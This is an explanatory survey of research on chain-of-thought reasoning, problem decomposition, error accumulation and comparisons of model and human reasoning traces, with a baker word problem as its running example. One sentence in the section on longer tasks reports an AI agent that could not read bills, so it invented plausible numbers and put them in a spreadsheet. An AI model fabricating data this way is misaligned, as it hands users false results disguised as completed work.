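A network that answers the baker problem in a single forward pass can fail because it computes the 48 too late to use it in the subtraction. If it writes "4 × 12 = 48" first, the 48 becomes part of the text, so the network reads it at the first layer of the next pass and can use all its layers for the subtraction. This has much the same effect as back-patching, but without a researcher having to intervene.

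### What a single pass can't do

Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and gives you a list of the shuffles. You could find where each cup ended up by going down the list and tracking the arrangement. A network that has to answer at once could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results the same way, and so on, so that 8 shuffles take 3 rounds and 1,000 take 10. Longer lists need more rounds, so some list will be too long for a network with a fixed number of layers, unless there is a quicker method. Most computer scientists think there isn't one. If the network can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, a few layers are enough for a list of any length.

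Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from written steps, depending on their number relative to the input length, n.

| Written steps | What the network can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve | The remainder when a sum is divided by 7 |
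| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory | No concrete problem known where so few steps help |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do (a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states) | The cups, which have 120 possible arrangements |
| About n² | Also whether a directed graph connects two points | Finding a way through one-way streets |
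| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that very short chains add so little because a network can, in effect, try them all at once. If each token is a 0 or a 1, T tokens allow 2^T different texts. When T is log₂ n, there are only n texts, and a wide enough network could check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

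Li and colleagues prove that a network of fixed depth can use T written steps to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute, where a gate is an elementary operation such as AND or NOT. In their proof, the network writes the output of one gate per token, so that later passes can read it. At each step, attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the feed-forward block computes the result. If multiplication, subtraction and halving each counted as a gate, the network would write 48, fetch it along with the 30 to write 18, and fetch the 18 to write 9.

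Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also modify the ordinary transformer. Each attention head must divide its attention equally among some tokens and ignore the rest, a token can't attend to itself, and the network can select some of its activations before rescaling them. Its numerical precision can grow slowly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues keep precision fixed, as in real networks, but they allow a different network for each input length, with the circuit's wiring built in. When precision can grow, the limits on a single pass also depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory.

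Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, one of which was essentially the cups problem, to see whether training finds such solutions. The networks solved that task well when they wrote out steps, but without steps their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. Written steps also show the network the correct intermediate results during training, which could explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions in the input, without letting them read their own predictions. On the tasks that seem to require serial work, these networks did worse than the ones that wrote steps, and the difference was largest for networks with few layers.

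The theorems are about inputs of growing length, so they have little bearing on a three-step problem. Even the cup task may be solvable in one pass. Thirty-two rounds of pairing would cover more than four billion shuffles, so a network with a few dozen layers could in principle handle any realistic list if it had learned the method. Other tasks have no known shortcut of this kind. In iterated squaring, one of the four tasks, the solver repeatedly squares a number and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 3 with the prime 47, the results are 9, 34 and 28. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly meet the conditions under which cryptographers assume no shortcut exists, but it was hard to learn without written steps, and a single-layer network could do it with them.

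Writing more text is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Jason Wei and others prompted a model to write a row of dots as long as a worked solution. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it extra passes but no intermediate results that later passes could read. Useful tokens, with no limit on their number, greatly expand what a transformer can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a result that a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer.

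### Facts that rarely appear in the same text

Written steps can also help a network that has plenty of layers, because its training text may rarely mention the relevant facts together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but neither is likely to mention the country and the capital's climate together. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two associations that were common in its training text.

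The argument is easiest to see with three variables. Let A be whether a mountain road is open, B whether the flour arrives, and C whether the bakery opens. Suppose the flour arrives on 90% of days when the road is open and 20% when it is closed, and the bakery opens on 80% of days with flour and 10% without. If the road affects the bakery only through the flour, then

P(C | A) = sum over B of [ P(C | B) × P(B | A) ]

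This gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% when the road is open and 24% when it is closed. If the road is open half the time, the bakery opens on 48.5% of all days. A network whose training text never mentions the road and the bakery together has learned no direct connection between them. Prystawski and colleagues found that such a network falls back on roughly the overall rate, so it would answer about 48.5% whether the road is open or closed. If it first works out how likely the bakery is to have flour, it can reach the correct 73% when the road is open.

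They proved a version of this for a model trained only on neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables, then tested it in a more complicated setting. They generated random networks of 100 binary variables, in which some variables influenced others, and kept ten with strong relationships between distant variables. For each network they trained a 10-layer transformer on a million samples, each listing the values of a small neighbourhood of variables. Twenty-five chosen pairs never appeared together in any sample. The transformer then had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other, either directly or after generating other variables and their values.

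Generating the intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate when the training samples came from true neighbourhoods. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from extra text alone. When almost every variable appeared in each training sample, steps made little difference. Some transformers trained on the wrong neighbourhoods, in which the variables seen together had little influence on one another. Steps didn't make their estimates accurate, because they had learned no reliable links to chain together. For strongly related pairs that appeared together in training, direct estimates were almost perfect, so steps were unnecessary.

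The researchers chose strong relationships on purpose, because with weak ones the overall rate would already be a good answer. Every training sample also ended with the variable to be predicted, so the transformers had practice writing other variables first. Each estimate was an average over ten chains. A single chain contains only one value for the flour, so with the road open it would put the bakery's chances at 80% nine times out of ten and at 10% the other time. Prystawski and colleagues found that the error was high with few chains, so writing one chain may hurt when the intermediate fact is uncertain.

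The locality argument explains why a solver needs an intermediate fact, such as Paris or the flour, but not why it should write that fact down. A network can link two facts internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But it may find the intermediate fact too late in the forward pass to use it, or not find it at all. This fits the results on SOCRATES, where the two ends of each question never appeared in the same document and models did much better when they wrote out the intermediate answer.

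### Right parts, wrong whole

A language model can answer both parts of a two-step question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the "compositionality gap" in 2022 and found it in GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test on newer models and a wider range of tasks, such as finding a word's opposite in Spanish or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten examples that showed only inputs and final answers.

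Llama 3 with 3 billion weights failed on 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose parts it could answer, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but the largest, with 405 billion weights, did no better than the 70-billion-weight model.

Models trained to write long reasoning before answering did better, but by very different amounts. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that the cause of the larger improvement is hard to identify because OpenAI doesn't disclose how o4-mini works. These figures come from 400 questions per model, and all four models are now at least a year old.

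Least-to-most prompting, which Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early way to make a model write out its subproblems. The model splits a question into simpler ones, then answers them in order with the earlier answers in view. For the baker, it might ask how many rolls there are, then how many remain after the sale, and then how many the baker gives away. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) lists two drawbacks: the user has to supply a strategy for splitting the task, and the text often grows with the square of the task's size. If each question repeats everything before it, 10 questions take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of text, and 100 take 5,050. Newer reasoning models don't need this kind of prompt. According to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), the steps they write before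 an answer may set a subgoal, do a calculation or check an earlier result.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied longer problems by drawing dependency graphs for multiplication, for logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and for choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the graphs grew. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. Training it on fully written-out steps didn't fix this.

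They also checked each number in the written solutions. A number could be wrong because the model miscalculated it, or because the model calculated correctly from an earlier wrong number. Inherited errors were usually more common, which suggests that the models could do single steps but had trouble keeping a long chain of them correct. In multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the steps, so the written steps can't have been the only source of those answers and aren't a complete record of the computation.

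Some partial success had a simpler explanation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the last digit of 47 × 83 right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models mostly matched patterns from their training data. They found that the pieces of calculation behind correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those behind wrong ones. This correlation doesn't prove their explanation, because frequent practice would also help a model that had learned the general rule.

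GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the decline with length also appeared in some later models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 benchmark on the Tower of Hanoi in which leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more. Six disks take at least 63 moves. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in theory express solutions to all the tasks they tested, so the failures seem to be about reliability.

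### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, it gets through 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Dziri and colleagues allow for the possibility of recovering from a mistake. Let ε be the chance of an error at a step that starts from a correct result, c the highest chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step, and s(n) the chance of being right after n steps. The solver is right after a step if it was right before and made no error, or if it was wrong and recovered, so

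s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

As n grows, this bound approaches c ÷ (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny, because a solver that continues from a wrong number will rarely reach the right one by luck. But a model that rereads and corrects its work would have a larger c. With ε at 1% and c at 10%, the bound approaches about 91%. The benefit would be smaller if the model also changed some right results to wrong ones, since that would raise ε.

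Repeating each step is another remedy. If three independent tries each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 99.97%

Over 100 steps, that raises the chance of success from 37% to 97%, using three times the computation. Voting on three attempts at the whole task would instead lower it to about 30%, the chance that at least two of the three are right. A majority vote helps only when each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, which is true of the single steps but not of the whole task.

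This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but a model's errors rarely are. All three tries come from the same weights and usually the same prompt, so a misleading phrase is likely to cause errors in all of them. In the extreme case, the 1% error rate could mean that the model always fails on a particular 1% of steps and never on the others. Voting would then leave the chance of success at 37%. If half of the errors were fixed in this way and half were random, voting would raise it to about 60%.

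### A million moves

Meyerson and colleagues applied these ideas to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate model call for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new arrangement. The model therefore never had to process the full history of moves.

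For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a lead of k = 2 votes would give the whole million-move solution about a 35% chance of having no errors, and a lead of three would give it about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. The researchers used a lead of three with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning, and got every move right. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but using it would have cost much more overall.

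The errors were less independent than the formula assumes. In a trial that ran 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But during the full solution, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had expected some shared errors, so they discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because they thought these were signs of a confused model. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

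The researchers, not the model, decided in advance that each step would be one move. They also supplied the strategy, though it was the one that models most often suggested when asked. Voting corrected wrong moves, but it couldn't have corrected a wrong strategy, because every voter had the same one in its prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and not insight. They describe early experiments in which models also propose and vote on ways to split a large multiplication, and call the results promising.

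The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. The only information the next call needs from earlier steps is the arrangement of the disks and the previous move, whereas someone editing a long report may need to remember a remark from forty pages earlier. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle too, but they used it to study how reliably models carry out a long plan.

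### How finely to split

Under the formula in Meyerson and colleagues' paper, one step per call is always cheapest. If each call handles m steps, two calls agree on a correct answer only if both get all m steps right, so the expected cost of a given level of reliability grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ p^(m − 1), where p is the accuracy per step. The formula assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of steps, but in practice the model also has to read the instructions in every call, which adds a fixed cost. The table gives the relative cost per step at 99% accuracy, first without a fixed cost and then assuming that starting a call costs as much as ten steps. Both columns leave out the number of votes, which changes little.

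| Steps per call | No fixed cost | Fixed cost of ten steps per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 27 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 151 | 154 |

With the fixed overhead included, about 27 steps per call is most efficient. A more accurate model could handle more steps per call, and longer instructions would also favour larger parts. The best number of steps per call therefore depends on the model and on the overhead of passing work along, much as the best subgoals in Correa and colleagues' framework depended on the search algorithm.

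Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' method, Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies, prompts a model to decide how to break a problem into smaller ones, or to declare it small enough to solve directly. The model solves the small problems and then merges their solutions, level by level, into an answer to the original. It can also mark one subproblem as depending on another. Suppose the task is to replace the names Lucy, Abdou and Olivier with their lengths plus one, reverse the list and give the first two items. The model can find the lengths 4, 5 and 7 separately, but it needs the full list 5, 6, 8 before it can reverse it. The final answer is 8, 6.

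Splitting a problem can introduce errors, because the model may divide it badly or merge the results wrongly. Suppose the model divides the problem correctly 98% of the time, solves each of two parts correctly 97% of the time and merges the results correctly 98% of the time. If every stage has to be right, it succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.97² × 0.98, or about 90%. Decomposition then helps only if the model would get the whole problem right less than 90% of the time in one attempt.

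Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found such crossover points with Llama 3 70B. One task was to take a particular letter from each word in a list and join the letters. When the prompts contained examples of that task, recursive splitting overtook least-to-most prompting between 20 and 50 words. When the examples came from other tasks, it overtook ordinary chain of thought between 10 and 20 words. On a task that required reversing a list of word lengths, the crossover came between 5 and 7 words. Splitting did not help on shorter lists. The baselines could sample several answers and pick the most consistent one, so that they used a similar amount of computation. However, the tasks are artificial, and the crossover points would differ for a stronger model.

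A mistake in one part often carried over into the merged answer, so the researchers prompted the model to fix any mistakes it found in the partial solutions while merging them, and they report that it could. A bad division is harder to repair. Each subproblem's description has to contain everything needed to solve it, because the model doesn't see the original problem while it works on a part. If the description were only "How many rolls are left after selling 30?", without the 48, the model couldn't answer it. Models that learn to hand work to other model instances face the same difficulty.

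### Chains that run too long

A model that reasons in one continuous chain can also write too little to solve the problem. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compares prompts that ask for shorter reasoning in different ways. It reports that the length of the reasoning matters more than the style of compression, and that each question has a sharp threshold, a minimum number of tokens the model needs to answer it correctly. This fits the theory that a problem requires a certain amount of serial work, although the threshold also depends on the model.

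Above the threshold, longer reasoning often goes with worse answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains that the same model wrote for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain was right 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more often, on average, than a randomly chosen one. Across all the benchmarks, the longest chain was right 5.4 to 18.8 points less often than a randomly chosen one. These comparisons leave out chains that never finished, many of which were stuck in a loop.

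Such results don't establish that the extra text causes the errors. A model that has made a mistake may write more because it is still looking for the answer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong responses are significantly longer than correct ones. It also reports that training a model to prefer shorter responses mostly shortened the wrong ones, though correct responses also became 10% to 25% shorter. Meyerson and colleagues saw the same pattern on a task where every question was about equally hard. Their model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers and about 1 in 10 for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. They treated length as a symptom of errors and discarded the long answers without trying to shorten them.

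It takes an intervention to tell which steps are unnecessary. *Think Less, Locally* stops a model's reasoning trace at a paragraph break and has the model continue from there. If a shorter continuation still reaches the right answer, the longer one contained steps the model didn't need, and the method trains the model to prefer the shorter one. In the baker problem, a model might write 9 and then check it by halving everything first. Dropping the check does no harm when the model has written 9, which is correct, but the check could have caught the error if it had written 48. A model that learns only from shorter continuations that turned out to be correct might therefore lose some of its ability to recover from mistakes.

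## How models' written steps compare with people's

Someone who solves the baker problem aloud leaves a record much like a model's chain of thought, going from 48 rolls to 18 to 9. To compare the two, researchers need to give people and models the same problems and describe both records in the same terms. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) tried this with 30 problems.

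The researchers recruited 240 people online, who each solved 1 to 13 problems while thinking aloud. After the researchers dropped transcripts that were nearly empty or not in English, 1,346 transcripts remained, with a median length of 326 words. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each solved the same 30 problems once, producing 450 reasoning traces with a median length of 475 words.

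The problems came in three types, ten of each, and none required specialist knowledge. Story problems, like the baker's, have one right answer and a known method. In diagnosis problems, the solver has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Case analyses involve several people with different interests and have no clear goal, so the researchers call them ill-structured.

### How the researchers scored decomposition

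Li, Kargupta and colleagues listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science research. The one closest to task decomposition is "decomposition and integration" (dividing a problem and combining the partial solutions). Hierarchical organisation (nesting smaller parts inside larger ones) and goal management (setting goals and adjusting them along the way) are closely related.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read every trace and marked the passages that showed each element. It then scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. One diagnosis problem is about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. Olmo-3-7B, a small model, wrote, "Let's start by breaking down the situation the user described", and GPT-4.1 labelled that passage as decomposition. The paper compares this with a participant's trace in which none of the labelled passages shows decomposition,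 although the participant reached the same diagnosis, that the two friends had different styles of communication.

A longer trace has more room for every element, so the researchers adjusted each score for length:

adjusted score = score × log(368) ÷ log(number of words in the trace)

The 368 is the median length of all the traces. A score of 2 becomes 2.57 in a trace of 100 words and 1.71 in a trace of 1,000, so adjusted scores can exceed 2. The adjustment uses the logarithm because extra words add less and less to the unadjusted score, which can't exceed 2. It raises the score of a human trace of median length by only about 2% and lowers that of a model trace of median length by only about 4%.

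The table gives average adjusted scores for a few elements. Forward chaining means working from known facts towards the goal, backward chaining means working back from the goal, and self-awareness means assessing one's own knowledge and abilities.

| Element | People, all traces | Models, all traces | People, correct traces | Models, correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition and integration | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 1.62 |
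| Hierarchical organisation | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Goal management | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Backward chaining | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The models' traces contained much more decomposition than people's, partly because the models were right more often. GPT-4.1, which also judged the answers, rated 507 of the human traces correct and 836 wrong, a success rate of 38%. The averages imply that about 80% of the model traces were correct. In both groups, correct traces contained more decomposition than wrong ones. Among correct traces alone, the gap between people and models shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.66 to 0.49. The paper also reports that self-awareness was more common in people, but among correct traces it was more common in models. The overall difference came largely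 from people who got the answer wrong, some of whom said they weren't good at this type of problem.

### What people leave unsaid

The models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements, so the result for decomposition may reflect a more general difference between models' written steps and people's think-aloud records. Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out that people who think aloud tend to leave out steps they have practised a lot. An adult might solve the baker problem by saying "forty-eight, eighteen, so nine", splitting it into three parts without saying so. A model that announces a plan and then does the same three sums would probably get a higher score for decomposition. Think-aloud data therefore understate how much people decompose problems, probably most for the steps they find easiest, though nobody has measured by how much.

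A model's trace can mislead in the opposite direction if it contains steps that played no part in producing the answer, as Dziri and colleagues' multiplication experiments suggest. A score of 1.52 measures how much decomposition a reader can find in the text. The network may have decomposed the problem differently or less.

The scoring may also favour models. The researchers checked GPT-4.1's scoring instructions against human judgement by developing them on a pilot set of human traces that two people had scored. But decomposition is easier to spot in a sentence that announces it, as Olmo-3-7B's did, than in an automatic transcript of someone thinking aloud. Deleting such announcements from the model traces and scoring them again could test for this.

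The study also provides little evidence about skilled problem solvers, because its participants were members of the public and GPT-4.1 judged most of their answers wrong. Experts might decompose problems more, because they know what the parts are. But if they recall whole templates, as in the hypothesis VanLehn reports, they might say less about decomposition.

### When a problem has no fixed method

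People used 41% fewer of the 28 elements on case analyses than on story problems, and models used 26% fewer. Both groups did much less step-by-step reasoning on case analyses, which is unsurprising when there is no known method to follow.

From story problems to case analyses, the average score for goal management rose by 0.09 in people and fell by 0.39 in models. The rise in people is tiny, but the difference between the two changes is very unlikely to be due to chance. Decomposition followed a similar pattern, falling by 0.34 in models and 0.08 in people in estimates that allow for differences between problems and between solvers. Models decomposed much more than people on problems with a known method, and the gap was smaller on messier problems.

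A case analysis doesn't come with a clear goal, so the solver has to decide what would count as a solution before dividing the problem. People's traces contained about as much of this work as before, or slightly more. The models' traces also contained much less checking on case analyses, while people's contained only a little less. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work in training that rewarded answers a program could verify.

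### Setting out the problem before solving it

The order of steps may matter as much as their number. To compare order, the researchers summarised each set of traces as a chain of seven elements. They built the typical chain by starting with the element that most often came first and repeatedly following the most common link to a new element. They built the successful chain from the elements and links most strongly associated with correct answers.

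They first did this for a separate collection of about 170,000 traces, in which 16 models solved more than 10,000 text problems. On the two problem types the paper examines most closely, the typical chain began with forward chaining, which came first in 36% of traces on problems with a fixed procedure and 45% on diagnosis problems. The successful chains began with selective attention, or picking out the relevant facts. In the baker problem, this would mean noting that the oven's age is irrelevant before multiplying 4 by 12. The researchers conclude that models most often start solving a problem before setting it out.

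The large collection, however, contains no human traces, so it can't show that people do any better. On the 30 shared problems, the typical model chain for case analyses had selective attention near the start, as did the typical human chain. On story problems, the successful chains of both people and models began with forward chaining, so starting the baker problem with 4 × 12 is not unusual. A model may also have set out the problem without writing it down, as Ye and colleagues' small network did.

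The successful chains of people and models had five of their seven elements in common: forward chaining, logical coherence, selective attention, goal management and compositionality, which is building complex ideas from simpler ones. Decomposition wasn't among the five, although it was one of the elements most strongly linked to correct answers in both groups. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that the shared elements may reflect what any solver has to do to solve the problems. If so, the overlap is weak evidence that models reason in a human way, just as the shared subgoals were in Li and McClelland's experiment.

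### Telling models which steps to take

If models can take the steps that lead to success but often don't, instructions might help. The researchers turned the successful chain of steps for each type of problem into written guidance and put it before the question. For dilemmas, they told the model to identify the conflicting values, then propose resolutions, then work out the consequences of each. They tested 15 models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Each model had originally solved half of its problems and failed the other half, so the test could show harm as well as improvement.

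The effect depended on how capable the model was. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average in the five strongest models, hardly changed in the middle five, and fell by 3.6 points in the five weakest. The strongest five gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on dilemmas. Results varied among the weakest five, with DeepScaleR-1.5B losing 13.1 points overall and Olmo-3-7B gaining 6.7. The researchers suggest that following a plan with several phases while solving a problem is itself demanding. Splitting a problem also had drawbacks in recursive decomposition, but here the limit is the model's ability to follow the plan.

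The gains on dilemmas may be inflated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the guidance and, for problems with no checkable answer, the reference answers too. GPT-4.1 graded each response by comparing it with the reference. The guidance could therefore have raised scores by making the models answer more like Claude Sonnet 4.5, without improving their reasoning. The test also compared guidance with no guidance, so it can't separate the benefit of the order of steps from the benefit of several hundred words of detailed advice.

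### Episodes in mathematical solutions

A second line of research uses categories developed by watching people do mathematics. In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld analysed hundreds of hours of video in which students and mathematicians thought aloud. He divided their work into episodes such as analysing the problem, planning, exploring ideas, implementing a plan and verifying the result, and later added monitoring, in which solvers keep track of their own progress. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied these categories, plus an eighth for giving the final answer, to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled the sentences, and its labels matched human labels for 86% of a test set of about 7,000.

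The table shows the percentage of Qwen-3-32B's tokens in each episode, with its reasoning mode on and off. The last two columns come from a smaller test on 50 school word problems similar to the baker's.

| Episode | Olympiad, reasoning on | Olympiad, reasoning off | School, reasoning on | School, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 21.9 |
| Analyse | 25.6 | 13.0 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
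| Plan | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 22.9 |
| Explore | 11.6 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Implement | 36.9 | 65.8 | 16.5 | 37.7 |
| Monitor | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Verify | 10.5 | 3.4 | 55.9 | 0.0 |
| Answer | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 13.4 |

With reasoning off, two thirds of Qwen-3-32B's text on the olympiad problems was calculation. With reasoning on, it wrote about five times as much. The share for planning hardly changed, and the shift was mostly towards analysing, exploring and verifying. On the school problems, more than half its text was checking. For DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, the figure on the same kind of problem was only 8%, so heavy checking is a habit of Qwen-3-32B and not of reasoning models in general.

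The episodes also came in a different order. Models without reasoning mostly went straight from analysis or planning to implementation. Reasoning models analysed and planned most at the start but continued to do some of both as they worked. They often went from exploring an idea to monitoring their progress and back. This is closer to means-ends analysis than to following a plan fixed at the start.

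In a sample of 500 traces from five reasoning models, correct answers were more common when exploring led to monitoring or more analysis, and less common when exploring took up a large share of the text. As with chain length, the direction of cause is unclear. The study's categories come from people, but it included no human traces, so the results don't show whether people divide their effort in similar proportions.

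A model with only 1.5 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, divided its text among the episodes in much the same way as DeepSeek-R1. At least nine of the 15 models that Li, Kargupta and colleagues compared with people had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, directly or through another model, so the 15 provide far fewer than 15 independent examples of how models reason.

The leading commercial models are missing from such comparisons because many of their developers hide the reasoning trace and show only the final answer. When Li, Fan and colleagues labelled the visible answers of three such models, the proportions of each label looked like those for models without reasoning. A final answer may leave out most of the exploring and checking that came before it, much as a person's written solution does.

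### Asking a model to sound like a student

Some of the difference between models and people could be style, which a model might drop if asked. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, using recordings of ten students who thought aloud while a computer tutor took them through chemistry calculations. At each of 630 steps, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and write what the student would say next, then compared its text with the student's actual words.

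They converted each utterance into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical meanings and values near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.16 when GPT-4.1 saw only the student's previous utterance and 0.19 when it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. These numbers are hard to interpret alone, because two students at the same step might not say similar things either.

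A more informative measure is coherence, meaning how closely each continuation matched the text before it. GPT-4.1's continuations matched more closely than the students' own, by 0.22 with the short context and 0.44 with the longer one. So giving the model more information made it less like a student in this respect. When one student, working on a small piece of the problem, said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote a step-by-step solution to the whole problem.

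GPT-4.1 also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but its average estimate of their chance of getting a step right was 69% with the short context and 83% with the longer one. A smaller open model showed the same patterns.

Borchers and colleagues think the cause may be that training text is mostly polished solutions by experts. They deliberately kept their prompt short, and a detailed description of how novices think might have produced better imitations. The data also come from only ten students and one subject. The experiment tests how well a model can imitate a novice, which is a different skill from solving a problem in its own way. Still, it suggests that the tidiness of a model's decompositions is hard to remove with a simple request.

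### Longer tasks

Recordings of people's computer use avoid part of the think-aloud problem because they include steps that people don't mention. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 workers with relevant professional experience, three for each of 16 tasks such as analysing data and designing a web page. Four AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, did the same tasks. Software divided each recording into steps, a language model labelled the steps and matched them between workers, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

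Agents and people shared 83.0% of their large steps, and the shared steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. People who worked without AI tools agreed with one another only slightly more, at 84.0%. But the agents' smaller steps inside each large one matched those of people who wrote programs only 34.9% of the time, and those of people who didn't only 7.1%. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos, which people mostly made with tools such as PowerPoint.

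The coarse agreement may come more from the tasks than from the workers. Instructions to clean some data, analyse it and prepare slides already contain a decomposition, and the analysis has to come before the slides. Wang and colleagues also found that the labels for agents' steps often repeated the instructions even when the agent had done something else. One agent couldn't read the numbers in images of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet. A label such as "extract the data" would match a person's step even though the agent had skipped that subproblem.

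An agent's steps on a software task may come from its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that widely used harnesses, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, instruct agents to find a bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix the code and check the result. An agent that works like a careful programmer may only be following those instructions. Researchers would have to remove the instructions to learn how the model would split the task by itself.

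The most direct test would be to give expert programmers and the strongest current models the same large software project and compare their plans, but there doesn't seem to be a published study of this kind. The result would depend on the model, because an expert could work much like one model and very little like another. *Delegent* (2026) reports that, on one set of programming tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol took an average of 84 turns in a long loop of editing, testing and fixing, while Claude Opus 5.5 planned before it acted and took 18.

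## What human-written solutions and human ratings teach

The differences between models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 presumably come partly from their training. People write worked solutions, rate whole answers or single steps, and sometimes decide how to split the task. These signals shape different habits, but they all apply to text, so none directly specifies how the network should divide a problem in its activations.

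### Imitating worked solutions

A demonstration for the baker problem might read "4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18, 18 ÷ 2 = 9". During training, the network gives a probability to each token of this solution, based on the question and the tokens before it. The update changes the weights to raise those probabilities by minimising

loss = − [ log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n) ]

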